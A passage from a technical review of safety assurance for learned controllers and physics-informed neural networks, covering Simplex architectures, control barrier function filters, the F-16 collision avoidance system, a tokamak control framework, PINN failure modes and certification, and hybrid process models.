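                  ┌──> learned controller ──> proposed action ──┐
measured state ───┤                                             ├──> monitor ──> machine
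                  └──> backup controller ───> backup action ────┘
```

The backup controller usually performs worse than the learned one but is simple enough to verify. The monitor passes on the learned controller's action if the backup could still keep the machine safe afterwards, and otherwise switches to the backup. No general switching rule exists, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design a rule for each use.

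Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which airlines had flown for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

### A safety filter for one variable

Switching to a backup is abrupt. A safety filter instead changes the requested action by as little as it can, and the usual way to build one is with a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state that is positive inside the limits, zero at the edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that

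$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the limit, $h$ may fall quickly. The closer the state gets to the limit, the more slowly $h$ may fall, and at the limit it may not fall at all.

In the simplest possible system the controller sets the speed of a single quantity, $dx/dt=u$, and the limit is $x\le1$. Take $h=1-x$ and $\alpha(h)=2h$. Since $dh/dt=-u$, the requirement becomes $-u\ge-2(1-x)$, or

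$$u\le 2(1-x).$$

The filter passes on the network's output if it obeys this rule and otherwise replaces it with $2(1-x)$. At $x=0$ the cap is 2, so an output of 1 goes through unchanged. At $x=0.9$ the cap is 0.2, so the filter reduces the same output to 0.2.

The guarantee takes one line. If $dh/dt\ge-2h$ at every moment, then

$$h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-2t},$$

which never reaches zero, so a state that starts below 1 stays below 1. As with a constraint layer, the proof doesn't depend on the network.

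A fixed cap on the action does not give this protection. If the only rule were $u\le1$, a network that kept outputting 1 would move the state from 0.9 to the limit in 0.1 time units and then past it.

### An unmodelled push

Now suppose that something nobody put in the model, such as a steady wind, pushes $x$ upwards at a rate of 0.5. The true equation is $dx/dt=u+0.5$, but the filter still applies the rule for $dx/dt=u$. If the network always requests more than the cap, the filter sets $u=2(1-x)$, and

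$$\frac{dx}{dt}=2(1-x)+0.5=2.5-2x .$$

At $x=1$ the filter allows no upward action, but the push still moves the state upward at 0.5. Even though the filter applies its rule correctly throughout, the state crosses the limit and settles at 1.25, where the filter's command of −0.5 cancels the push.

Ames and colleagues note that noise and modelling errors may force a real system out of the safe set, and that a barrier filter will then drive it back. In this example, the system returns only once the push stops. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) shows more generally that, under a disturbance of limited size, the system stays within a larger set than the one the designer chose. Here, the larger set is $x\le1+\delta/2$ for pushes of up to $\delta$. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) relies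 on the same weaker guarantee.

A designer can respond by making the rule steeper or by adding a margin for the largest expected push. The table shows where the state settles if the network always requests more.

| Rule | No push | Push of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $u\le2(1-x)$ | 1 | 1.25 |
| $u\le20(1-x)$ | 1 | 1.025 |
| $u\le2(1-x)-0.5$ | 0.75 | 1 |

The steeper rule can fail even with no push, because real controllers act at intervals. If this one updates every 0.1 time units, the rule allows an action of 2 at $x=0.9$, which takes the state to 1.1 by the next update. The margin works, but it closes off the top quarter of the permitted range when there is no push, and it requires knowing that the push won't exceed 0.5. Neither rule helps if the actuator is too weak. If it can lower the state at a rate of only 0.3, a constant push of 0.5 will keep raising the state indefinitely.

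The filter's error also stays hidden until the controller operates near the limit. Suppose the network tries to hold the state at 0.5 by requesting $u=2(0.5-x)$. With the same push, the state settles at 0.75 and the filter never intervenes, so tests with that network would all pass. If the company later trains a new network to work as close to the limit as possible, the error in the filter's model will begin to matter. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

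### Finding the safe set

In the example any state below the limit is safe, since the controller can stop instantly. Most machines have momentum. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour: it has not broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no action can now prevent the crash. The filter therefore has to keep the car in the smaller set of states from which it can still stop. With a maximum braking rate $a$, a distance $d$ to the wall and a speed $v$, that set is

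$$v^2\le 2ad .$$

At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the road is wet and the brakes slow it at only 4, a filter that assumes 5 and brakes at the last permitted moment will let the car hit the wall at about 9 metres per second.

This formula is easy because the car has only two variables, distance and speed. One general method divides the range of each variable into steps and works out which grid points are safe. With 100 steps per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. A drone has 12 variables, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation, so it would need $10^{24}$ points. Other methods avoid the grid, but Hobbs and colleagues say that methods for finding sets of safe states don't generally scale to complex systems, and that the sets they find may be far smaller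 than the true one. When that happens, the machine has to avoid many states that are safe.

Checking only the state that the machine is about to enter takes far less computing than making a map of every state. The monitor predicts where the proposed action will lead, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. It accepts the action if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as standing still in an empty lane. But the prediction becomes less reliable the longer the manoeuvre lasts, and every error in the model carries over into it.

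Checking each manoeuvre as it comes up also allows the backup controller to be complex. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe. If the backup controller's new plan fails the check, the machine can keep following the last plan that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. Only the checker and its model of the aircraft have to be trusted.

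### Fighter jets, a fusion machine and a robot arm

The best-documented deployment is also on the F-16, though the opaque controller there is a human pilot rather than a learned system. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force had begun to install in late 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it made that one manoeuvre, compares the path with a digital terrain map, and takes over when the path would come too close to the ground.

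The system's first requirement was to do no harm, its second was not to interfere with the pilot, and its third was to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out how late it could act, the developers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then counted an automatic recovery as a nuisance unless it began within the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground. A safety filter that users can switch off must rarely intervene unnecessarily, as well as rarely miss a real danger.

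In a more recent case, the controllers inside the limits are learned. In September 2026 the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory announced a framework called PACMAN for tokamaks, machines that hold a very hot gas, or plasma, in a magnetic field. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The laboratory's account, *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), describes four stages. The first collects measurements and flags faulty ones, the second runs the learned models, and the third turns their outputs into commands. The fourth keeps each command between a fixed minimum and maximum before sending it on. These limits cover heating power, gas valves, coil currents and the angles of the mirrors that aim the microwave beams.

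The paper reports five experiments. In one, a network trained by trial and error in a simulator set the heating power alone, within the hard-coded limits. In another, a model estimated the probability of a tearing mode, an instability that degrades the plasma. When the estimate passed 10 per cent, the controller redirected one microwave source to prevent the instability, and at 20 per cent it redirected a second. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that the model gave about 200 milliseconds' warning, while conventional controllers react only after a tearing mode has begun. Installing the first model took months and the second a couple of days, which fits the claim that engineers can replace the learned part quickly when the structure around it stays the same.

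PACMAN's limits are fixed caps on actions, like the rule $u\le1$ above. They stop a network from commanding a dangerous voltage, but they contain no model of the plasma, so they can't rule out a harmful sequence of permitted commands. The experiments tested how well the learned parts controlled the plasma, so their success provides little evidence of how much protection the caps give.

The Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich tested the protection, but only in simulation. Its *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a project for the Japanese company Hitachi, in which a robot arm with a learned motion planner had to move a workpiece while a person walked into its workspace. The institute surrounded the planner with several protective measures and ran 10,000 scenarios. Each measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and combining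 them all raised it further. In some scenarios, the measures intervened even though the planner would have finished safely without them. The institute considers the lost productivity acceptable, but its account gives no figures for the safety gain or the productivity loss.

Other designers try to reduce needless interventions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the backup controller passes the learned one some information to help it trigger the switch less often.

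### Limits that the sensors miss

A filter can enforce only limits that it can measure. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this on a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With only a colour camera, it failed in 85 per cent of trials. With an infrared camera as well, it succeeded in all 20 trials, though that result is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 14 per cent.

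Ordinary accuracy would have understated the problem, because most of the test data were safe. A simple classifier that used only the colour images labelled 87 per cent of the data correctly, but when safe and unsafe cases counted equally, it scored 63 per cent, not much better than guessing.

Unlike the barrier rule, these filters rely on another network, even though the filter was supposed to be the small, understood component. Kim and colleagues trained the filter's model from data because nobody can write down an equation for melting wax as a camera sees it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that such filters can underestimate danger in situations unlike their training data, and then fail to prevent even previously encountered kinds of failure.

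Engineers can still calibrate a learned filter by scoring actions known to be unsafe and setting the threshold so that the filter accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most $\delta$. This requires at least $1/\delta-1$ recorded unsafe actions, which is 99 for a bound of 1 per cent and 999,999 for a bound of one in a million. New unsafe actions must also come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

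The calibration holds for a bad filter too, but a bad filter refuses more actions. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much of this refusal is unavoidable. They group recorded actions that look alike to the filter. If a group contains even one unsafe action, a filter that treats the whole group alike must refuse all of it to stop that action. For example, if 150 of 1,000 safe actions share a group with an unsafe one, such a filter must refuse at least 15 per cent of the safe actions to stop every recorded danger. In a simulated navigation task, they compared three designs with the same bound on accepted dangers. The design that processed the camera images with a separate network, trained only on safety labels, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

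### When there is no safe fallback

All these designs need a safe fallback. A car can stop, and a drone with rotors can land. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it circle in clear airspace, and that a spacecraft move to an orbit that never meets its neighbour's. Even a sound manoeuvre can be wrong at a particular moment, so the F-16 system must not pull up during a landing or while refuelling from a tanker.

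Two limits can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and about to enter a forbidden zone, with no manoeuvre in its list that avoids both. One system that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the more critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter the zone to avoid the ground. Each of its two filters is correct by itself, but the designer has to decide which one takes priority.

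PACMAN sends no command when a controller lacks valid measurements or when two controllers disagree, but *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* acknowledges that with a fusion plasma, inaction can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. The paper suggests adding a prepared sequence that shuts the plasma down gently. To serve as a Simplex backup, that sequence would have to work from every state the learned controllers might steer the plasma into, and a monitor would have to detect the last moment at which the sequence would still work.

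## Whether physics in the training loss secures anything

Constraint layers and safety filters act whenever a system runs, whereas the penalty in a physics-informed neural network (PINN) acts only during training. The penalty can help only if training makes violations of the physics small everywhere the network will be used and small violations imply small errors, and neither condition holds automatically.

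### Training on the convection equation

The convection equation describes something that a steady flow carries along, such as dye in a stream:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+\beta\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=0 .$$

Here $u(x,t)$ is the concentration at position $x$ and time $t$, and $\beta$ is the speed of the flow. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) used this equation as a test in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* because its solution is known. On a ring of length $2\pi$, a starting wave $\sin x$ travels around the ring, so $u=\sin(x-\beta t)$.

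The network takes $x$ and $t$ and returns one number, $\hat u$. Its loss has three terms:

$$\frac1{N_u}\sum_i\big(\hat u(x_i,0)-\sin x_i\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{N_f}\sum_j\Big(\frac{\partial\hat u}{\partial t}+\beta\frac{\partial\hat u}{\partial x}\Big)_j^2+\frac1{N_b}\sum_k\big(\hat u(0,t_k)-\hat u(2\pi,t_k)\big)^2 .$$

The first term fits the network to the starting wave. The second penalises violations of the equation at randomly chosen points. The third makes the two ends of the ring match, so whatever leaves at one end re-enters at the other. Training uses no measurements of the later wave, so the network must learn the movement from the equation.

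The network had four layers of 50 neurons, and Krishnapriyan and colleagues tried many learning rates and at least ten random starts for each case. The network did well at low speeds, but its relative error reached almost 100 per cent once the speed $\beta$ exceeded 10. A network that returned zero everywhere would have an error of exactly 100 per cent. For an equation describing a substance that spreads while it reacts, the error was about 50 per cent with a diffusion coefficient of 2 and 93 per cent with a coefficient of 5.

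### Why the penalty made training harder

A short calculation shows how the penalty can push training the wrong way. Suppose the network has learned the shape of the starting wave but not its movement, so it returns $a\sin x$ at all times. With $\lambda=1$ and many sample points, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-a)^2+\beta^2a^2\big],$$

which is lowest at $a=1/(1+\beta^2)$. At $\beta=1$ that is a wave of half the correct height. At $\beta=30$ it is a wave of about one thousandth of the correct height, so the network can lower its loss by flattening the wave almost completely. A flat output satisfies the equation perfectly and breaks only the starting condition.

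Being nearly right also does little to lower the loss. At $\beta=30$, a full-height wave moving at a speed of 29 has a loss of 0.5, the same as a network that returns zero everywhere.

Real training passes through more complicated states than these. Krishnapriyan and colleagues plotted the loss around their trained networks and found that the surface was smooth at $\beta=1$ but grew more rugged at higher speeds, where training got stuck at a high loss. Raising $\lambda$ also made the surface more rugged. Lowering it made training easier, but the network didn't obey the equation.

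They trace part of the trouble to the derivatives in the penalty. A ripple with $k$ waves around the ring has a slope $k$ times its height, so differentiation magnifies fine ripples much more than broad ones, and the loss squares the result. By their rough estimate, the sensitivity of the penalty grows as $(\beta N)^2$ for convection, where $N$ is the number of grid points needed to describe the solution. With $\beta=30$ and $N=100$, $(\beta N)^2$ is nine million. An optimiser has to take tiny steps to avoid overshooting in the sensitive directions, so it makes little progress in the others.

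The network was large enough to represent the solution, because the same network found it under a different training schedule. In curriculum training, the engineer first trains the network at a low speed, then raises the speed in small steps, starting each step from the weights learned in the last. The network can therefore already produce a moving wave when the equation gets harder. This cut the relative error from 90 to 2 per cent at $\beta=30$, and from 96 to 5 per cent at $\beta=40$. For the spreading and reacting substance, Krishnapriyan and colleagues instead trained the network on one short stretch of time after another, which cut the error in the worse of the two cases above from 93 to about 2 per cent.

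Basir (2022), in *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)*, tested more directly whether the network or the penalty was at fault. A small network fitted the solution of a flow equation when it trained on the correct values, but failed when it trained on the equation instead. Basir blames the derivatives too, since a network's early predictions are mostly noise and differentiation amplifies noise. But sampling may also have contributed. The true solution drops from 0.5 to −0.5 within about a millionth of the range, and the 2,048 evenly spaced points were much too far apart to resolve the drop. Away from the drop the solution is constant, and every constant satisfies the equation, so the penalty at those points is the same for the right constant as for any other.

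### Better optimisers and weak baselines

Better optimisers have since removed much of the difficulty, at least for small networks. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) used a Gauss–Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The method takes too much computation for most networks, but it was practical for theirs, which had at most tens of thousands of weights. On a one-dimensional model of fluid flow, about three hours of training on one graphics processor reduced the largest violation of the equation to about $10^{-8}$. They then trained a second network to correct the remaining error and reached $10^{-13}$, close to double-precision rounding error. An earlier PINN for a related fluid problem had an error of about $10^{-3}$.

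In *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026) report that the size of the violation on a three-dimensional problem depended on the optimiser. The standard method, Adam, typically stalled at a mean squared violation of about $10^{-4}$. A newer method reached $10^{-6}$ with 15 per cent more computation per step, and a third, which needed more computation still, reached $10^{-10}$, equivalent to a typical violation of $10^{-5}$ before squaring. *Fourier Feature Pyramids for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) notes that recent high-precision PINNs still rely on computationally intensive refinement of this kind.

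An accurate PINN isn't necessarily better than the alternatives. McGreivy and Hakim argued in 2024 that weak baselines and reporting biases had made people too optimistic about machine learning for fluid equations. A baseline is weak when the conventional solver in a comparison is slower or less accurate than the best one available. Wang and colleagues cite this criticism and don't claim that their method is faster than others. They use PINNs to look for undiscovered solutions and say they aren't proposing PINNs as general-purpose solvers.

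Speed comparisons can also mislead. Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, cite a PINN for the diffusion-sorption equation, which describes how contaminants spread through groundwater. The PINN gives an answer in 0.0027 seconds, while a conventional solver takes 60 seconds. The first figure excludes training time, and Eiras and colleagues show that this network badly violates its equation.

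### A small residual and a large error

The amount by which a network's output violates its equation is the residual. Engineers can calculate it without knowing the true solution, which makes it tempting to treat it as the error. Take the equation $du/dt=u$ with $u(0)=0$, whose solution is zero at all times. Suppose the network starts at the correct value and has a constant residual of 0.001. Then

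$$\frac{d\hat u}{dt}=\hat u+0.001,\qquad \hat u(t)=0.001\,(e^{t}-1),$$

and at $t=10$ the network predicts 22 instead of 0. The squared residual, which is what training minimises, is one millionth throughout.

How much error a residual can cause depends on the equation. The table assumes correct starting values and a residual that never exceeds 0.001.

| Equation | What happens to a small error | Largest possible error at $t=10$ |
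|---|---|---|
| $du/dt=-u$ | It dies away | 0.001 |
| Convection on a ring | The flow carries it along, and new errors add to it | 0.01 |
| $du/dt=u$ | It grows exponentially | 22 |

A small residual everywhere guarantees an accurate solution of the convection equation because that equation has a stability estimate, a proven limit on how much it amplifies errors. Mathematicians derive such estimates from the equation itself, and they don't have one for every equation.

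In *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025) trained the same PINN several times on an equation for fluid moving through porous material, starting each run from different random weights. Every run reached a residual of about $10^{-6}$, but the solutions differed from one another by about $10^{-4}$ on average, and by $10^{-3}$ where they were steepest. Only one solution should exist, so at least some of the runs had errors far larger than their residuals.

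This happened because training concentrated on the steep region and neglected the rest. In a related problem, giving the steep region more weight could make the solution worse. Dividing the residual by the local steepness worked much better, and the runs then agreed to about $10^{-8}$, the same size as the residual. Comparing runs can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, as with the hybrid models that Loman and Baker retrained.

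### Bounding the residual everywhere

Measuring the residual at sample points may also miss the worst violations. When Eiras and colleagues sampled the diffusion-sorption network at 10,000 points, the largest squared residual was 0.0011, but with a million points it was 21.09.

To rule out such surprises, a method has to bound the residual over whole regions. Interval arithmetic does this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the residual is $t-t^2$ for $t$ between 0 and 1, whose maximum is 0.25. Both $t$ and $t^2$ lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can't exceed 1. This bound is correct but loose. Splitting the range into two equal pieces and bounding each separately lowers it to 0.75. Ten pieces lower it to 0.35, and a hundred to 0.26.

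Eiras and colleagues' method, ∂-CROWN, gets tighter bounds by enclosing each curved function in the network between two sloping lines. It does the same for the derivatives that appear in the equation, passes the bounds from layer to layer, and keeps splitting the region where the bound is furthest from the sampled values. They applied it to four PINNs from earlier work, on a laptop:

| Equation | Largest squared residual, 10,000 samples | Largest squared residual, 1,000,000 samples | Proven upper bound | Time for the proof |
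|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion-sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

These bounds hold for every point in the stated range, including points that nobody sampled, but computing them is slow. The Burgers network took 13 minutes to train and three days to check. Eiras and colleagues expect the bounds to get looser for equations with higher derivatives and for larger networks.

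They also state that the method gives no formal guarantee about the error in the solution. A large residual can mislead as well. The Allen–Cahn network's squared residual exceeds 10 somewhere, but its average solution error was only 0.008. For Burgers' equation, they compared the residual and the solution error at different stages of training and found that both fell together, which is encouraging but applies to one equation.

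### Candidates for fluid singularities

Mathematicians have combined accurate PINNs with rigorous checks to study whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where a velocity or its gradient becomes infinite in finite time. They often look for flows that keep the same shape while they shrink and intensify. For a one-dimensional model that blows up at $t=1$, such a flow has the form

$$\omega(x,t)=\frac{1}{1-t}\,\Omega(y),\qquad y=\frac{x}{(1-t)^{1+\lambda}} .$$

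Substituting this into the flow equation removes time and leaves an equation for the shape $\Omega$ and the scaling rate $\lambda$ (not a penalty weight here). The PINN represents the shape.

In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang and colleagues built much of what they knew about the solutions into the network. They transformed the inputs to impose symmetries and multiplied the output by a factor that makes it decay correctly far away, so the penalty had to enforce only the equation. They found new families of unstable singularities, which form only if the starting flow is exactly right. A simulation that steps forward in time tends to drift away from these, whereas a PINN can search for the singularity's shape directly. For two solutions of the one-dimensional model, the residual of $10^{-13}$ was small enough for a computer-assisted proof, which they were then preparing.

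Such a proof starts from an approximate solution and shows that an exact one lies nearby. The equation $x^2=2$ illustrates the steps. Take the candidate 1.4142, whose square falls short of 2 by $\varepsilon\approx0.000038$. If the exact solution is $1.4142+e$, then

$$2.8284\,e+e^2=\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e=C(\varepsilon-e^2),\quad C=\frac{1}{2.8284} .$$

A solution with $|e|\le\rho$ exists if $C(\varepsilon+\rho^2)\le\rho$, and some $\rho$ satisfies this whenever $4C^2\varepsilon\le1$. Here $4C^2\varepsilon$ is about 0.00002, so an exact solution exists within about 0.000014 of the candidate.

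For a fluid, the unknown $e$ is a whole function, and $C$ measures how strongly the equation amplifies a residual near the candidate. Because $C$ is squared in the condition, the residual may have to be extremely small. With an amplification of 22,000, as in the growth equation at $t=10$, it would have to be below about $5\times10^{-10}$.

Interval arithmetic makes the numbers in such a proof reliable by computing with ranges that account for every rounding error. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a talk abstract in which Tristan Buckmaster, a co-author of *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, describes this as "transforming numerical evidence into rigorous mathematical fact".

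Work by Ganeshram and colleagues shows that a good candidate can still be far from a proof. Their PINN found a possible singularity in unbounded space for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Whether training worked depended on the built-in structure. It consistently failed when they imposed a certain mirror symmetry, and succeeded when they dropped the symmetry and let the singularity travel at a speed the network could adjust. They then replaced the trained network with splines, which are polynomials joined piece by piece and are easier to bound. Using interval arithmetic, they certified that the splines' residual is about $10^{-5}$ overall and at most about $10^{-3}$ at any point.

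They had not yet proved stability. A companion paper, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$* (2026), reduces the proof to certifying a finite list of estimates, some of which may need refinement. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the candidate promising but wrote in September that a rigorous proof of its stability was still lacking and might take enormous effort.

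Two months later Levent Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, can develop a singularity without any outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they built an approximate solution numerically and then used rigorous perturbation theory to turn it into an exact one. The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Tao doesn't mention a PINN in his outline, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the approximate solution was produced.

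### Where the assurance comes from

The assurance therefore comes from the later check. The penalty helps by leading training to candidates worth checking, including some solutions that other methods had failed to find. But a low training loss is only evidence from sampled points, as the diffusion-sorption network shows. Ganeshram and colleagues had already replaced the network trained with the penalty when they certified their residual.

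This kind of assurance suits mathematics, where a solution needs to be certified only once, better than engineering. An engineer who retrains a PINN on new data has to repeat the check, which could take weeks with a method like ∂-CROWN, whereas the mass balance in the serial bioreactor model still holds after retraining without any check. The equation itself may also be wrong, as with constraint layers. An operator asked to rely on a PINN should request a proven bound on the residual over the full operating range, a stability estimate that converts that into a bound on the solution's error, and measurements that support the equation.

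## Whether structure makes predictions reliable outside the data

Machines sometimes run in conditions that nobody has measured. Advocates of built-in structure usually argue that its equations still hold there, while a plain network has nothing to guide its predictions. In tests, how far this is true depends heavily on which data the engineers hold back from training.

### A centrifuge and a crystalliser

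A decanter centrifuge is a spinning drum that separates particles from a liquid. The particles settle against the wall, a screw pushes them out as sediment, and clearer liquid leaves at the other end. Zhai, Ehret and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing decanter centrifuge process design with data-driven material parameters in multi-compartment modeling*, collected 238 measurements from a laboratory machine, using milk calcium, PVC and limestone in water. Their white-box model divides the drum into compartments linked by mass balances. It is poor at describing how fast particles settle when they crowd the liquid and how much the screw compacts the sediment.

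Zhai and colleagues compared three learned models: a serial hybrid whose network supplies a correction for each of those two quantities, a parallel hybrid, and a network alone. All three did about equally well when the researchers held back a fifth of the data at a time.

They then trained the models on a narrow band of spinning speeds, from 178 to 280 times the force of gravity for limestone and from 547 to 906 for the other two materials. That left 101 measurements for training and 137 for testing, including some at only 11 times gravity. The network alone now predicted negative amounts of solids in the outgoing liquid. For milk calcium, it also wrongly predicted that slower spinning would leave the liquid cleaner. The parallel hybrid did better, but above 800 times gravity it predicted that faster spinning would make the liquid dirtier. The serial hybrid's error for the liquid was about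 the same as in the easier test. At low speeds, its prediction approached the solids content of the incoming mixture, which is correct because a drum that barely turns separates almost nothing.

This supports the doubt about parallel hybrids, whose networks keep adding corrections where they have no data. But the test also suited the serial hybrid, because its equations already describe how settling depends on spinning speed and its network had to extrapolate only a correction. The equations would have helped less if the new conditions had involved something they ignore, such as particles that aren't round. For the sediment, all three models got worse outside the training band and differed less from each other.

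A serial arrangement doesn't guarantee good extrapolation, as a crystalliser at the Technical University of Denmark shows. This heated tank boils water off a citric acid solution under vacuum until crystals form. Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes*, had data from seven batches, which differed in their starting conditions and in how the operators ran them. They held back one whole batch at a time and trained on the other six. Their equation for the rate of evaporation is

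$$r=k\,\big(p_{sat}(T)\,x_w-p_{vessel}\big),$$

where $p_{sat}(T)$ is the vapour pressure of water at temperature $T$, $x_w$ the fraction of water in the solution and $p_{vessel}$ the pressure in the tank. A similar formula gives the heat that the steam supplies. The errors below combine temperature and mass.

| Model | Training error | Error on withheld batches | Standard deviation between batches |
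|---|---|---|---|
| Equations alone | 2.77 | 3.32 | 1.01 |
| Rates multiplied by a linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 | 0.61 |
| Rates multiplied by a neural correction | 1.79 | 2.27 | 1.96 |
| Networks in place of the rate formulas | 1.20 | 2.91 | 2.77 |
| Polynomials in place of the vapour-pressure and steam curves | 2.33 | 13.4 | 2.49 |

The neural correction fitted the training batches slightly better than the linear one but predicted new batches worse. With only seven batches, the gap between 1.88 and 2.27 could easily be chance. The standard deviations are more informative because they show that the neural correction's error varied about three times as much from batch to batch, so an operator would not know when to trust it.

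The polynomials did worst by far, even though they replaced only small parts of the equations. Villumsen and colleagues explain that the surrounding formulas can amplify small errors in a learned curve. The evaporation formula can do this because it subtracts one pressure from another. If the vapour term is 0.16 bar and the tank is at 0.15 bar, a 5 per cent error in the learned vapour pressure shifts the vapour term by 0.008 bar, which changes the difference, and therefore the evaporation rate, by 80 per cent. A 5 per cent error in a factor that multiplies the whole rate changes it by only 5 per cent. Consistent with this, the polynomial model did about as well as the neural corrections when it kept the original evaporation formula and learned only the heat supply.

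In practice, the best hybrid was modestly better than the equations alone, predicting when crystals would form with a typical error of 6.7 minutes instead of 8.6. Both relied on a fixed rule for how concentrated the solution must get before crystals appear, and that rule seems to have failed in one batch that crystallised late and at a lower temperature.

### Networks that conserve energy

Mechanics has exact laws that hold far beyond any dataset, so it ought to be a good place for built-in structure. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built conservation of energy into a network. Let $q$ stand for the positions of a system's parts and $p$ for their momenta. The network outputs a single number, $\hat H(q,p)$, which plays the part of the energy, and the motion follows from its slopes:

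$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial q}.$$

By the chain rule, the learned energy changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\hat H}{dt}=\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial p}-\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial q}=0 .$$

This is true for any weights, but it applies to the learned energy $\hat H$, not the true energy $H$. Consider a puck of mass 1 that slides on level, frictionless ice, so that $H=p^2/2$. Suppose the network learns $\hat H=p^2/2-0.01q$, as if the ice sloped slightly. The error in the force is 0.01 everywhere. The network predicts that a puck starting at $q=0$ with a speed of 1 reaches a speed of 2 after 100 time units, having travelled 150 units. The learned energy is still exactly 0.5, but the true energy has risen from 0.5 to 2.

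Greydanus and colleagues' network kept the true energy much closer to constant than an ordinary network did on simulated springs, pendulums and orbiting bodies. But when they trained it on measurements of a real pendulum, which slowly loses energy to friction, it predicted a pendulum whose energy stayed roughly constant. They call this a fundamental limitation, since the design cannot account for friction unless someone models it separately.

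In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022), Gruver, Finzi and colleagues tested which part of a Hamiltonian network's design improves its predictions. They used simulated pendulums linked by rods or springs and ran each model for 20 times as long as its training examples. Among models with equally accurate trajectories, Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than ordinary ones. Training ordinary networks with a penalty that pushed them towards the Hamiltonian form brought almost no benefit.

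A much simpler change did. An ordinary network learns how fast the positions change and how fast the velocities change, as if the two were unrelated. But the rate of change of position is the velocity, by definition. When Gruver and colleagues wrote that into the model and let the network learn only the acceleration,

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\mathrm{NN}_\theta(q,v),$$

it came close to the Hamiltonian network on many of the systems. The remaining gap appeared in systems described by angles. For linked pendulums, the formula for the energy is much shorter than the formulas for the accelerations, so a network can learn it more easily.

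The simpler model also worked on systems with friction. On simulated walking and hopping robots, which have motors and push against the ground, the network that learned only acceleration did best, and Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary networks on every robot tested. But an ordinary network did best on two of three other systems, a pendulum near magnets and a spinning rotor.

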